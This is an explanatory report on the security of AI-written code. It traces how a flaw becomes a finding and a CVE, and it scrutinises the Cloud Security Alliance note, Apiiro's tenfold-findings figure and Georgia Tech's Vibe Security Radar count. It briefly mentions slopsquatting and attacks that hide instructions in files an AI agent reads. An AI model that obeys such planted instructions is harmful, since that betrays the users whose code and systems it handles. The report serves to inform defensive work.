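# The Cloud Security Alliance's report of a surge in CVEs from AI-generated code

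## How a flaw in code becomes a finding and a CVE

On 4 April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a research note on the security of software written with AI. It reported that developers at Fortune 50 companies who use AI commit code at three to four times the rate of their colleagues and introduce security findings at ten times the rate. The tenfold figure comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities*, a blog post by the security vendor Apiiro. The note drew attention because programmers were widely adopting AI tools and because its title announced a surge in CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

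A scanning program can produce thousands of findings before anyone has looked at them, but a CVE normally exists because somebody had good evidence of a flaw and someone chose to make it public. Most flaws never receive a CVE.

### The flaw

Suppose an open-source project makes booking software for small theatres, and a developer wants a page that greets returning customers by name. She asks an AI coding tool to write it. Such tools write code for developers, and range from systems that complete a half-typed line to agents that carry out a whole task. Some people describe the software they want and accept the result with little or no review, which is known as vibe coding. But this developer tests the page with her own name, and it works. The code takes the name from the web address and prints it on the page unchanged.

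That last step is the flaw. An attacker can replace the name in the address with a small script and send the link to a customer, whose browser will run the script as if the theatre had written it. Attackers usually want to steal the cookies that hold a visitor's session information, according to MITRE's *CWE-79*, which uses a nearly identical welcome page as its example. The best repair is to encode the output so that the browser shows special characters as text instead of treating them as instructions. Filtering the input works less well. MITRE gives the example of a chat program that has to let people type a heart, "<3", even though "<" also opens a piece of web code.

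Security people call this type of weakness cross-site scripting, or XSS. Its number, CWE-79, comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a dictionary of weakness types published by the non-profit MITRE. A CVE number, by contrast, identifies one instance of a weakness in a particular product. GCVE's *CWE-79*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists about 67,700 entries for this single type, some of them duplicates because the list draws on several catalogues. Cross-site scripting came first in MITRE's 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses, which drew on 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

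Studies of AI-written code often use a coarser list, the OWASP Top 10, from a group that works on web application security. The current edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), sorts 248 of the dictionary's 968 weakness types into ten categories. OWASP chose eight of the categories from test data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. Cross-site scripting, which OWASP describes as frequent but low in impact, falls under "Injection", ranked fifth.

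### From commit to finding

The developer saves her work as a commit, a recorded change to one or more files. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, stores each commit with a unique identifier, its author and its date. A view called "blame" shows which commit last changed each line, so an investigator can trace a flaw to the change that introduced it.

Next she opens a pull request, which asks the project to accept her commits into the main code. Colleagues can read the changes, comment on them, and either merge or reject them. This review is the first chance to catch the flaw. If a reviewer notices the unescaped name and she corrects it, the flaw is removed before any theatre installs the code, and the only trace is a comment on the pull request.

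The project may also run a scanner, most commonly a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. A scanner such as CodeQL follows data from a "source", where an outsider controls a value, to a "sink", where the program does something sensitive with it. In the booking software, the source is the web address and the sink is the line that writes to the page. If CodeQL finds a path between them and detects no step that cleans the data, it raises an alert. That alert is a security finding, but nobody yet knows whether an attacker could exploit the path.

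Often an attacker could not exploit the code that a scanner flags. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java programs, each with a known vulnerability. The check for cross-site scripting raised 730 alerts, in 60 projects, that did not pass through the known vulnerable code, and the study counted these as false. They then worked out by hand why 500 such alerts, fifty from each of the ten noisiest checks, were harmless. In 37%, the program had already checked or cleaned the value, or some other constraint in the code made it safe. Another 29% were in code that attackers could not reach, such as tests and setup scripts. In 28%, CodeQL had misjudged who controlled the value or who could see the result. The theatre's greeting page would belong to that last group if only an administrator could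 open it, because CodeQL would raise the same alert even though no outsider could use the page for an attack.

The same ten checks also missed most of the known vulnerabilities within their scope, detecting 7 of 81 overall and 2 of 24 for cross-site scripting. Sajadi and colleagues picked the checks that raised the most false alerts, so their results do not describe CodeQL as a whole. But the results do show that a scanner can report many findings that overlap very little with the real flaws.

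Other studies also find that many scanner alarms are false. *Memoir* (2026), a paper on filtering false alarms, cites studies in which more than half of a scanner's reports on real projects were false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms that reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent had already checked, and 328 of them (76%) were false. Those alarms concerned general bugs, such as division by zero, so the percentage does not apply directly to security findings. Each alarm took a person 10 to 20 minutes to check, and security findings probably take about as long. Over two-thirds of the papers covered by a literature review, *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), name false positives as a recurring complaint of developers.

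### From finding to CVE

Suppose the scanner misses the flaw in the greeting page, as it easily might, and the project releases the software. A year later, a security researcher types a script where the name should go, sees it run, and privately tells the maintainers. The researcher's test is human confirmation that the flaw can be exploited.

According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, the maintainers usually then open a draft advisory, discuss the problem privately, and prepare the fix in a private copy of the code. Once the fix is out, they publish the advisory, which describes the vulnerability and normally tells users which version to install. An advisory does not need a CVE number, but the maintainers can request one from GitHub, which usually reviews the request within 72 hours, reserves a number, and publishes the CVE details after the advisory is public. This process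 is available only for public repositories.

GitHub can do this because the CVE Program authorises it to assign numbers, along with many other organisations, including software makers, researchers and national response teams. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the current version of which took effect on 25 August 2026. An organisation should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its remit that is public or soon will be. The flaw must be exploitable in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a coding habit that merely looks bad does not qualify. In doubtful cases, the rules favour assigning a number.

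The new entry usually carries a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current version, scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. The score measures severity and is "not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD scores only a flaw's built-in characteristics, not whether anyone is attacking it or how much it matters to a given organisation. It assumes the worst where information is missing, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10.

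The theatre flaw ends up with a CVE number. Most flaws never get one, often for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are.

- **Repair before release.** A flaw that a reviewer or scanner catches in time gets no CVE. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, the policy of one body that assigns numbers, requires that the flaw be present in publicly released software and not only in development branches.
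- **Private code.** Under the CVE Program's rules, organisations should not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. A bank's internal payroll program could contain hundreds of confirmed flaws without adding one entry to the catalogue. Online services are less clear-cut, since the rules forbid excluding a product just because it runs in the cloud. But they press for disclosure mainly where a flaw could do significant harm or where outsiders need to act, and a minor flaw that a company repairs on its own servers meets neither test.
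- **Reluctance.** GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE* reports that vendors and maintainers often hesitate to request a number, particularly for less severe flaws.
- **Silence.** Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it. Of 832 CVEs in Java projects that *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined, 361 (43%) had silent fixes. Those flaws did get CVE numbers. A flaw that is fixed silently and never gets a number is invisible to any study that starts from the catalogue.

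And some flaws simply stay in the code because nobody finds them.

Findings and CVEs are also counted differently. Say there is a flaw in one shared function that prints the customer's name on forty pages of the booking site. An automated tool may list forty findings because, as OWASP notes, such tools treat every instance as unique. Human testers tend to list a repeated flaw once. Under the CVE rules, the flaw would get one number, since one repair removes it everywhere. Even if ten other products had copied the function, they would all share that number. So there is no fixed ratio for converting a count of findings into a count of CVEs.

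### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

When someone says that AI has led to more vulnerabilities, the claim could be about any of four quantities.

*Flaws per unit of code* is a rate, measured per commit, per thousand lines or per programming task. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found one flagged weakness per 1,739 lines in Python files whose comments credited GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. It used files collected in February 2024, so the figure is now out of date. *Total flaws introduced* is the rate multiplied by the amount of code. *Flaws discovered* also depends on how hard people look and how good their tools are. *Flaws publicly recorded* depends on all of this and on the rules and habits of disclosure described above.

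The four can move in different directions. Suppose a company that writes software for its own use gives its developers AI coding tools and, around the same time, buys a better scanner. For simplicity, assume every finding is a real flaw.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flaws per 100 commits | 5 | 3 |
| Total flaws introduced | 50 | 120 |
| Share of flaws that the scanner finds | 40% | 75% |
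| Flaws discovered | 20 | 90 |
| CVEs | 0 | 0 |

Each commit now contains 40% fewer flaws, but the company introduces 2.4 times as many overall because it writes four times as much code. Its security team sees 4.5 times as many flaws as before, and much of that increase comes from the new scanner. None of this appears in the public catalogue. A vendor's report that findings had more than quadrupled and a manager's report that code quality had improved would both be true.

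Which number matters depends on the question. Someone choosing between an AI tool and a human programmer for a task wants the rate of flaws. The people who repair the flaws care about the total, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Apiiro's tenfold figure is a count of findings, including false alarms, so it is closest to the number of flaws discovered.

### How much code AI writes

The total depends on how much code is written, and AI now writes a large share of it, although nobody has measured that share well. In July 2026, The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reported an estimate from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, that AI writes roughly half of all committed code. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes a researcher as saying that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, appears in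 more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. The two estimates are compatible because the second covers a single tool and only public code. It also can include only commits in which the tool is visible, and a developer who pastes in a chatbot's suggestion may leave no trace of it.

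## The Cloud Security Alliance note and its sources

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit association that publishes guidance and runs training and certification, originally for cloud computing and now also for AI. Working groups of volunteers, many of them from member companies, write much of its official research and release drafts for peer review. In August 2026, for example, the association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026) announced the latest edition of its Top Threats report, which describes the concerns of people who work in cloud security.

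The Alliance published the note on AI-written code on Lab Space, a separate site, under the label "Unofficial AI-assisted Research". The label means that AI helped generate the text and that it did not go through the Alliance's official review. The site's listing for October 2026 credits that month's papers to an automated pipeline named AWESOM-Orbert 4000. The same pipeline may have produced the April note, but the October listing doesn't establish that. The Alliance modified the note on 20 May 2026.

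The note may still be right, but each of its claims is only as reliable as the study it came from, and the Alliance's name adds little to that evidence.

### Where the numbers come from

The note compiles measurements made by others. Two of its main figures come from the vendors Apiiro and Veracode. A third comes from the Vibe Security Radar, a Georgia Tech project that looks for CVEs caused by AI-written code. The note's figures on invented package names match those in *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2024). The note also claims that developers with AI help write less secure code while feeling more confident about it. That result comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), although the note credits another paper.

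| Claim in the note | Original source | Kind of evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers using AI commit three to four times as much code, with ten times the security findings | Apiiro | A vendor's scan of corporate code | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| 35 CVEs in March 2026 trace back to AI-generated code, nearly six times January's number | Georgia Tech | A university lab's search of public vulnerability records | January to March 2026 |
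| 45% of AI-generated code samples fail a security test | Veracode | A vendor's test on set programming tasks | Published in July 2025 |
| About 20% of the packages that AI models recommend do not exist | Spracklen and colleagues | An academic test of 16 models | Published in 2024 |
| Developers with an AI assistant write less secure code and are more confident in it | Perry and colleagues | An academic experiment with 47 people | Published in 2022 |

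Only Georgia Tech counted CVEs; the other figures in the table measure different things. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper proposing a security check for AI-generated code, gives Georgia Tech's running total as only 74 as of 20 March 2026. The surge in the note's title is therefore based on a few dozen entries from one project.

The gap is widest between the CVE count and the Fortune 50 figure. Apiiro counted findings in a large company's code, most of which is private and so outside the CVE catalogue. Georgia Tech started from published vulnerabilities and traced each repair back through the project's history to see whether an AI tool had written the faulty code. This is possible only where the history is public, which in practice means open-source projects.

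The two figures cover almost entirely different code. Even if all of Apiiro's findings were real and dangerous flaws, hardly any would appear in Georgia Tech's count, and that count would be much the same if Apiiro's customers had never used an AI tool. The two results could still have a common cause, since the same tools are in use in both places. But neither source supports the conclusion that the tenfold rise in findings produced the rise in CVEs, though a reader who sees them side by side under a title about a CVE surge could easily draw it.

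The note also wrongly presents Apiiro's tenfold figure as a difference between two groups of developers. Apiiro's post compares developers who use AI with their colleagues on the number of commits, but the tenfold figure is a comparison over time. AI-generated code produced about ten times as many findings a month in June 2025 as in December 2024. The distinction matters because a monthly total also rises when more developers take up the tools, even if nobody's code gets worse.

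It is also unclear how many companies the figure covers. The note refers to Fortune 50 enterprises in the plural, but SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025), published the same day as the report, describes a study of "a Fortune 20 enterprise" with more than 7,000 developers. A company that size produces a lot of code, but its results would reflect only one set of working habits and one rollout of one tool, GitHub Copilot.

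### Two findings credited to the wrong papers

The note cites *Lost at C* (2022), an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, for its claim about insecure and overconfident developers, but the experiment's result is much more reassuring. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which small memory mistakes often become security holes. Some students had help from code-cushman-001, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The students with AI help produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others, and *Lost at C* describes the effect on security as small.

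Only the experiment by Perry and colleagues fits the claim. They recruited mostly university students, plus a few professional programmers, and randomly gave about two-thirds of them access to an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. After dropouts and exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web. Each task was short and involved a well-known security risk. In one, participants had to write a function that opens files only from a permitted folder. In another, they had to add a student's name and age to a database, where careless code lets an attacker insert their own commands.

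On four of the five tasks, participants with the assistant wrote insecure answers more often. The difference generally remained after the researchers accounted for programming experience and earlier exposure to security. Participants with the assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who spelled out the task or asked only for small helper functions got more secure code, while those who fed the assistant's earlier output back in as a new prompt sometimes repeated a flaw or made it worse.

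Perry and colleagues dropped a sixth task from the analysis because its wording was too vague. It asked for code that takes text from a user and displays it in the browser, as the theatre's greeting page does. Many participants avoided the danger by accident because they showed the text in a pop-up or a log. None of those who used the assistant to write the text into the page itself cleaned it first.

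The two experiments do not really contradict each other. Sandoval and colleagues tested only C, and the one C task in the later experiment also gave mixed results. The later study used a more powerful model and let people adjust its settings. That study also has obvious limits. Its comparison group had 14 people, so one person shifts the group's result by seven percentage points, and two-thirds of all participants were undergraduates.

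The age of the experiments is a bigger problem for a note written in 2026. Both used models from 2022 or earlier, which answered one request at a time and could not run or test what they wrote. Such results go out of date quickly. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an interview study, cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had already fallen from about 37% to 27%. The same paper summarises both user experiments and keeps their results apart, so the confusion in the note was avoidable. The overconfidence finding may well still hold, since it concerns people as much as models, but an experiment with Codex can't show whether it does.

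The second mistaken reference is for the note's claim that GitHub Copilot's code review, which comments on code before a developer merges it, often misses serious vulnerabilities. The note cites *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), which looked for weaknesses in code that Copilot and two similar tools had written but did not test Copilot's code review.

The finding comes from Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, and the note's wording is close to theirs. They tested the feature on code samples with known vulnerabilities from open-source projects in several languages. It frequently missed critical flaws, including cross-site scripting and SQL injection, the database attack described above. Most of its comments concerned minor matters such as style and typos. This bears directly on whether AI review can make up for flaws in AI-written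 code, though it describes only one product as of September 2025.

In both cases the claim and the cited paper are real, but the paper is about something slightly different. People make this sort of mistake, and language models make it often. A review would probably have caught it, because the abstracts alone show the mismatch. Both claims still stand, with better support than the note gives them, but the errors are a good reason not to quote anything else in the note without checking the original source.

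### Invented package names

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public registries, and an AI model sometimes recommends one that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can register it and fill the package with malicious code, a trick known as slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that about 20% of the recommended packages were invented. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for openly available ones, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current tools. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that developers do install such packages once someone has registered the name. But a malicious package is malware rather than a flaw in a product, and it normally gets no CVE,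 so this problem too is largely separate from the surge in the note's title.

The note also covers attacks on the coding tools themselves, such as hiding instructions in a file that an AI agent will read.

### How credit for the figures shifted

Later articles have repeated the note's material and misattributed some of it. GetSetLive's *The Hidden Risks of AI-Generated Code* credits the Cloud Security Alliance with tracking the 35 CVEs of March 2026, but Georgia Tech tracked them. It also says Veracode tested more than 100 models on 576,000 samples. The 576,000 figure comes from the study of invented package names, which was unrelated to Veracode.

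Daily AI Bites' *Vibe Coding's Security Debt* does credit Georgia Tech and names the researcher, Hanqing Zhao. But its passage on the count matches the note's almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. Readers who see 35 CVEs in the note and in both articles might think there were three separate counts, but all three trace back to the same Georgia Tech project.

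## Apiiro's study of Fortune 50 code

Apiiro sells software that inspects companies' code for security problems. On 4 September 2025, Itay Nussbaum, one of its product managers, published the post containing the tenfold figure. Apiiro had run its Deep Code Analysis engine on tens of thousands of repositories and the work of several thousand developers, some of whom used AI coding tools. SiliconANGLE, whose account describes a single company, puts the number of repositories at 62,000.

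| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3 to 4 times as many | Developers without AI |
| Pull requests | Nearly a third fewer | Unclear |
| Security findings | 10 times as many | Both other teams and an earlier date |
| New findings a month in AI-generated code | Over 10,000 in June 2025 | About a tenth of that in December 2024 |
| Trivial syntax errors | Down 76% | Unclear |
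| Logic bugs | Down more than 60% | Unclear |
| Privilege escalation paths | Up 322% | Unclear |
| Architectural design flaws | Up 153% | Unclear |
| Exposed Azure cloud keys | Nearly twice as often | Developers without AI |

A privilege escalation path lets someone with limited access gain more, such as when a theatre customer can reach the page where staff issue refunds. An architectural design flaw is a flaw in how the parts of a system fit together, such as a login process that one part skips. The Azure keys are credentials that programs use to access Microsoft's cloud service, so anyone who finds one in the code may also be able to get in.

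### Two meanings of "ten times"

Nussbaum writes that AI-assisted teams shipped ten times as many security findings, which most readers will take as a comparison with teams that did not use AI. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore had some basis for presenting the figure as a difference between groups of developers, although only the tenfold rise over six months comes with dates and a monthly total. TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster* repeated both versions. They may well describe the same figure, since SiliconANGLE's account mentions only an increase among Copilot users that peaked in mid-2025.

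Suppose the comparison between teams is right. A developer without AI might make 20 commits a month with 2 findings, while a colleague with AI makes 60 to 80 commits with 20 findings. The rate rises from 10 findings per 100 commits to between 25 and 33, so the colleague's commits contain 2.5 to 3.3 times as many findings on average. That is much worse, but far smaller than the tenfold increase in total findings. Commits also vary in size. If the colleague's are three times as long, her code has about as many findings per line as the other developer's.

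The rise over time could come entirely from wider use of the tools, as in this invented company of roughly the size that SiliconANGLE describes:

| Per month | December | June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using AI | 500 | 2,500 |
| AI-written commits by each of them | 20 | 40 |
| All AI-written commits | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Other commits | 190,000 | 100,000 |
| Findings per 100 commits, AI or not | 10 | 10 |
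| Findings in AI-written code | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Findings in other code | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| All findings | 20,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, findings in AI-written code rise tenfold because five times as many people use the tools and each person uses them twice as much. The company's total stays the same because AI-written commits replace commits that people used to write by hand. A real company would probably also write more code overall, which would raise its total. But Apiiro published no total for code written without AI, so nobody outside Apiiro can tell how much of the increase was new and how much came from AI-written code replacing handwritten code.

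Growth in use on roughly this scale is plausible. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on activity data from 22,000 developers at companies that use Faros' analytics software. Between the company's 2025 report and this one, the share of developers using an AI tool every week rose from 40% to 60%, and the share of AI-generated code that they accepted rose from 20% to 60%. Together, those changes would multiply accepted AI code by 4.5 even if the tools offered each user no more code than before. The two reports cover different sets of companies, so this is only a rough indication.

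The monthly total of 10,000 findings also looks less dramatic when spread over 7,000 developers, at about 1.4 each. Nussbaum wrote that the increase was accelerating, but his data end in June 2025, at the highest point, and Apiiro has not published a later count.

### Do the figures fit together?

Nussbaum sums up the other results by saying that AI is "fixing the typos but creating the timebombs", where the timebombs are privilege escalation paths and design flaws. Escalation paths rose 322%, to 4.2 times as many, and design flaws rose 153%, to 2.5 times as many, so both increases were well short of tenfold.

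If Apiiro measured everything on the same base, these serious flaws became a smaller share of all findings. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 findings in December were escalation paths, or 5%, there would be 211 among the 10,000 findings in June, or about 2%. The share of design flaws would have fallen by three quarters. Most of the growth must then have come from other kinds of findings, and SiliconANGLE names open-source dependencies and insecure coding as the two main sources.

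When a developer adds a dependency (a package that the program relies on) with known vulnerabilities, a scanner can report every one of them. Neil Carpenter, an architect at the security firm Minimus, gave the security company ReversingLabs the example of nginx, a widely used web server. The copy that developers usually download from the public site Docker Hub had 83 known CVEs, 27 of them high or critical, while a hardened copy had none. An AI tool that picks the usual copy could add dozens of findings to a company's scan with one line, without having written any of the faulty code. The vulnerabilities would be a real problem for the company, but they would add nothing to the public catalogue of CVEs because they are already in it.

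The figures may have different baselines, though. IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos, but creating ‘timebombs’* (2025) presents the 322% as a comparison between AI-assisted code and ordinary code. If that means 4.2 times as many escalation paths per commit, developers who make three to four times as many commits would produce 13 to 17 times as many paths in total. Escalation paths would then have grown faster than findings overall, and Nussbaum's warning would hold.

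The reported improvements also depend on the base used to measure them. If syntax errors fell by 76% per commit, the extra commits would bring the total back up to between 72% and 96% of its original level. The total number of logic bugs could rise.

The result on cloud keys is easier to interpret, because a working key in the code is dangerous regardless of the code around it. AI-assisted developers exposed Azure keys nearly twice as often as their colleagues. If Apiiro counted per developer, that is fewer keys per commit, because AI-assisted developers made so many more commits. SiliconANGLE adds that developers without Copilot were more likely to expose generic tokens, which connect one program to another. The difference may be due more to the projects than to AI. Microsoft owns both Azure and GitHub, which makes Copilot, so teams that build on Azure may have been more likely to use Copilot.

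### Large pull requests

Apiiro attributes the danger to the difficulty of reviewing the code. AI-assisted developers made more commits but bundled them into fewer pull requests, each touching more files and services. If the drop of nearly a third in pull requests applies to the same developers as the other figures, each pull request contained 4.5 to 6 times as many commits as before and about 15 times as many findings. "It's really hard to do a proper review" of a very large pull request, Nussbaum told IT Brew.

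In one example he gives, a single AI-driven pull request changed an authorization header in several services, but one service that depended on them did not get the update. An authorization header is the part of a web request that carries proof of the sender's identity. If the theatre's booking site, payment service and staff database all checked the same header, an AI tool might rename it in the first two only. The staff database would still check for the old name and not find it. If the database rejected such requests, people would see an error and somebody would soon fix it. But if it treated a request without the header as coming from a trusted program inside the company, an outsider might be able to read staff records, and nobody would see an error. Apiiro describes the real failure as silent and says it could have exposed internal parts of the system.

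A reviewer could easily miss this, because a pull request shows the lines that changed and the fault was in a service that had not changed. To catch it, she would have to know that the forgotten service exists and reads the same header, which she is less likely to think of after reading forty files of correct edits. Smaller pull requests would give her more time for each, but would not by themselves reveal the missing edit. An automated test that sends a request through all the services would be more reliable.

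Other data support the claim that review is under strain. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the average pull request was 51% larger and touched 60% more files. The median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without review. However, developers also merged 16% more pull requests each, whereas Apiiro found a decrease. *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025), an earlier Apiiro post, reported that pull requests across dozens of companies had increased by 70% since late 2022, while the number of developers had increased by only 20%. Larger pull requests appear to be a common result of AI use, but the decrease in their number may be specific to the company that Apiiro studied.

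Overloaded review also explains less of the increase than Nussbaum suggests. Overloaded reviewers let more flaws through, but they don't increase the number written. Apiiro describes its tenfold figure as vulnerabilities entering the pipeline before review can catch them. If Apiiro counted them at that stage, the quality of review can't account for the increase, and developers must have written more code, written worse code, or added more packages with known vulnerabilities.

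### What Apiiro did not publish

The most important missing figure is the number of lines changed, which would let readers work out whether AI-written code had more findings than other code of the same length.

Apiiro also did not explain how it decided which developers, or which code, to count as AI-assisted. It might have used Copilot licences, usage records or traces in the commits. The choice affects the result, because counting by licence would include code that licence holders typed by hand.

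The post also doesn't show that the two groups of developers were alike. People who take up new tools early may already have been the busiest programmers, or may work on new projects where everyone commits often. This problem is hard to avoid, even for researchers who try. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that METR, an organisation that has run controlled trials of AI tools with programmers, concluded that such trials had become nearly impossible because enthusiasts were reluctant to work without AI. But Apiiro could at least have compared the same developers before and after they started using AI.

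The post gives no false-alarm rate either. If 70% of findings are false in both groups, the ratio between the groups is still ten. The ratio overstates the difference only if a larger share of the findings in AI-written code are false, for instance because such code more often repeats a harmless pattern that the scanner flags. The false-alarm rate matters much more for the 10,000 findings a month, which could include thousands of real flaws or a few hundred. Apiiro did not say how severe the findings were, so readers cannot tell how many needed urgent repair.

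Security specialists disagreed about whether to believe Apiiro's findings. Jeff Williams, a co-founder of Contrast Security, told ReversingLabs that the studies he had read found about as many vulnerabilities in AI-generated code as in other code, and he wondered whether Apiiro's figures came from "noisy and weak detectors". He also doubted the fourfold increase in speed, citing a Google study that found developers 10% faster with AI and a METR study that found them 19% slower. Those studies are a weak objection to the commit figure, because a developer can make many more commits without finishing a task sooner. O'Reilly reports that METR now considers AI tools more useful than they were in early 2025. Carpenter, by contrast, thought a tenfold rise in findings was believable. He compared AI tools to entry-level programmers who have the technical skill but don't know the company's systems,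 and he expected far fewer findings where companies give the tools clear rules.

Apiiro had a commercial interest in reporting a large number. The post ends by recommending the company's own "AI AppSec Agent", which finds and repairs security problems, and calls it "a false economy" to adopt AI coding tools without one. Apiiro was using the number before the post came out. SC Media's *AppSec under AI pressure with Idan Plotnik of Apiiro*, an interview with the chief executive at the Black Hat 2025 security conference, advertised "10x more vulnerabilities". Nussbaum's February 2025 post also had a tenfold figure, but it was for the number of repositories with interfaces that failed to check users' permissions and input.

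The wording has also become stronger over time. When Apiiro launched a new scanner, Ynetnews' *New Apiiro AI SAST uses deep code analysis* reported the company as saying that "application risk has increased tenfold". A count of findings can't support that, since risk depends on whether anyone can exploit them. Apiiro made much the same point at the launch, arguing that traditional scanners flood teams with alerts without separating theoretical problems from real ones.

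### Evidence from other companies and experiments

Five months later, Apiiro published a follow-up, *More Code = Wider Attack Surface* (Nussbaum, 2026), which examined a Fortune 500 customer with 14,000 developers and 26,500 repositories. Nussbaum repeated the tenfold figure, this time only as a comparison between teams, and gave no new count of findings. He did count open-source packages, which are relevant to the dependency problem. Repositories where developers used Copilot had 43% more of them per commit than other repositories.

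The follow-up's other numbers are hard to reconcile with the original study. Copilot repositories averaged 349 commits and 6.6 developers, while the others averaged 195 commits and 2.7 developers. That is about 53 commits per developer with Copilot and 72 without. This estimate is crude, since a few huge repositories can distort the averages, but it doesn't show a three- or fourfold advantage. Having more developers could explain why the Copilot repositories had more commits and used more packages. Nussbaum reports sevenfold productivity gains for the best performers, but only 44% of developers improved at all after getting Copilot.

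The company had 267 Copilot licences by November 2025, enough for fewer than 2% of its developers. Its number of packages had grown by 44% since June 2023, and such a small group of users can hardly have caused most of that growth.

Academic studies of earlier tools found much smaller effects on output. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one study that linked AI use to 2.4% more commits, and another that found 5.9% more code contributions after open-source projects adopted Copilot. Both studies predate the agents that now carry out whole tasks, so current gains are probably larger. But Apiiro's figure is so much higher that differences between the developers it compared probably explain some of the gap.

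Faros' data give a better indication of whether quality fell, although they cover bugs in general and don't count security bugs separately. Bugs per pull request rose by 29% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Since the average pull request grew by 51%, that works out at roughly 15% fewer bugs per changed line. Faros says it has not yet checked whether the increase remains after adjusting for size. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request more than tripled and developers merged more pull requests, yet monthly incidents rose by only 58%. The figures may come from different companies, since Faros required data from only six for each measure. Each team's later quarters are also usually the ones with more AI use, so the effects of AI are mixed with those of anything else that changed over those two years.

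Opsera, which sells tools for managing software development, did compare vulnerabilities per line of code. TechIntelPro's *Opsera 2026 AI Coding Impact Report* (2026), a reprinted announcement, reports that AI-generated code has 15% to 18% more vulnerabilities per line than human-written code. The announcement does not explain how Opsera identified either kind of code, so the figure deserves the same caution as Apiiro's. The two figures are compatible, though. At Opsera's rate, a developer would produce ten times the vulnerabilities by writing about 8.5 times as much code. If she makes three to four times as many commits, each would need to be two to three times as long as before, which is plausible given how much larger developers' pull requests have become.

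Experiments avoid the problem of volume by giving everyone the same task. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers program with and without Copilot, using ready-made security functions such as those for encryption. No one produced a fully secure solution in either condition, even though participants knew the researchers would assess security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared developers who had the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI, and found no significant difference in the security of their code, though programming experience did make a significant difference. Small experiments can miss a modest effect, and neither of these can show what happens when a company's developers use AI all day for months. But if AI made each piece of code several times less secure,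 experiments like these would probably have detected it. Most of Apiiro's tenfold figure more likely came from developers producing far more code with AI.

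## Georgia Tech's count of CVEs traced to AI tools

The Cloud Security Alliance's report bases the CVE surge in its title on the Vibe Security Radar, which Hanqing Zhao and colleagues at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) have run since May 2025. "Everyone is saying AI code is insecure, but nobody is actually tracking it," Zhao said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The newest count on the project's dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78 vulnerabilities traced to AI tools out of 46,831 advisories from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. Most press reports use the count of 74 from four days earlier.

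The dashboard labels all 78 cases as CVEs, but one of its ten most recent entries, a flaw in the PDF library PDFME, has only a GitHub advisory number.

### From an advisory back to a commit

One entry, CVE-2026-32021, concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Feishu, a workplace messenger. Users can list the IDs of the people whose Feishu messages the agent should accept. Before version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw also compared the list with the sender's display name, which senders can change freely. An attacker could get past the check by changing their display name to an ID on the list.

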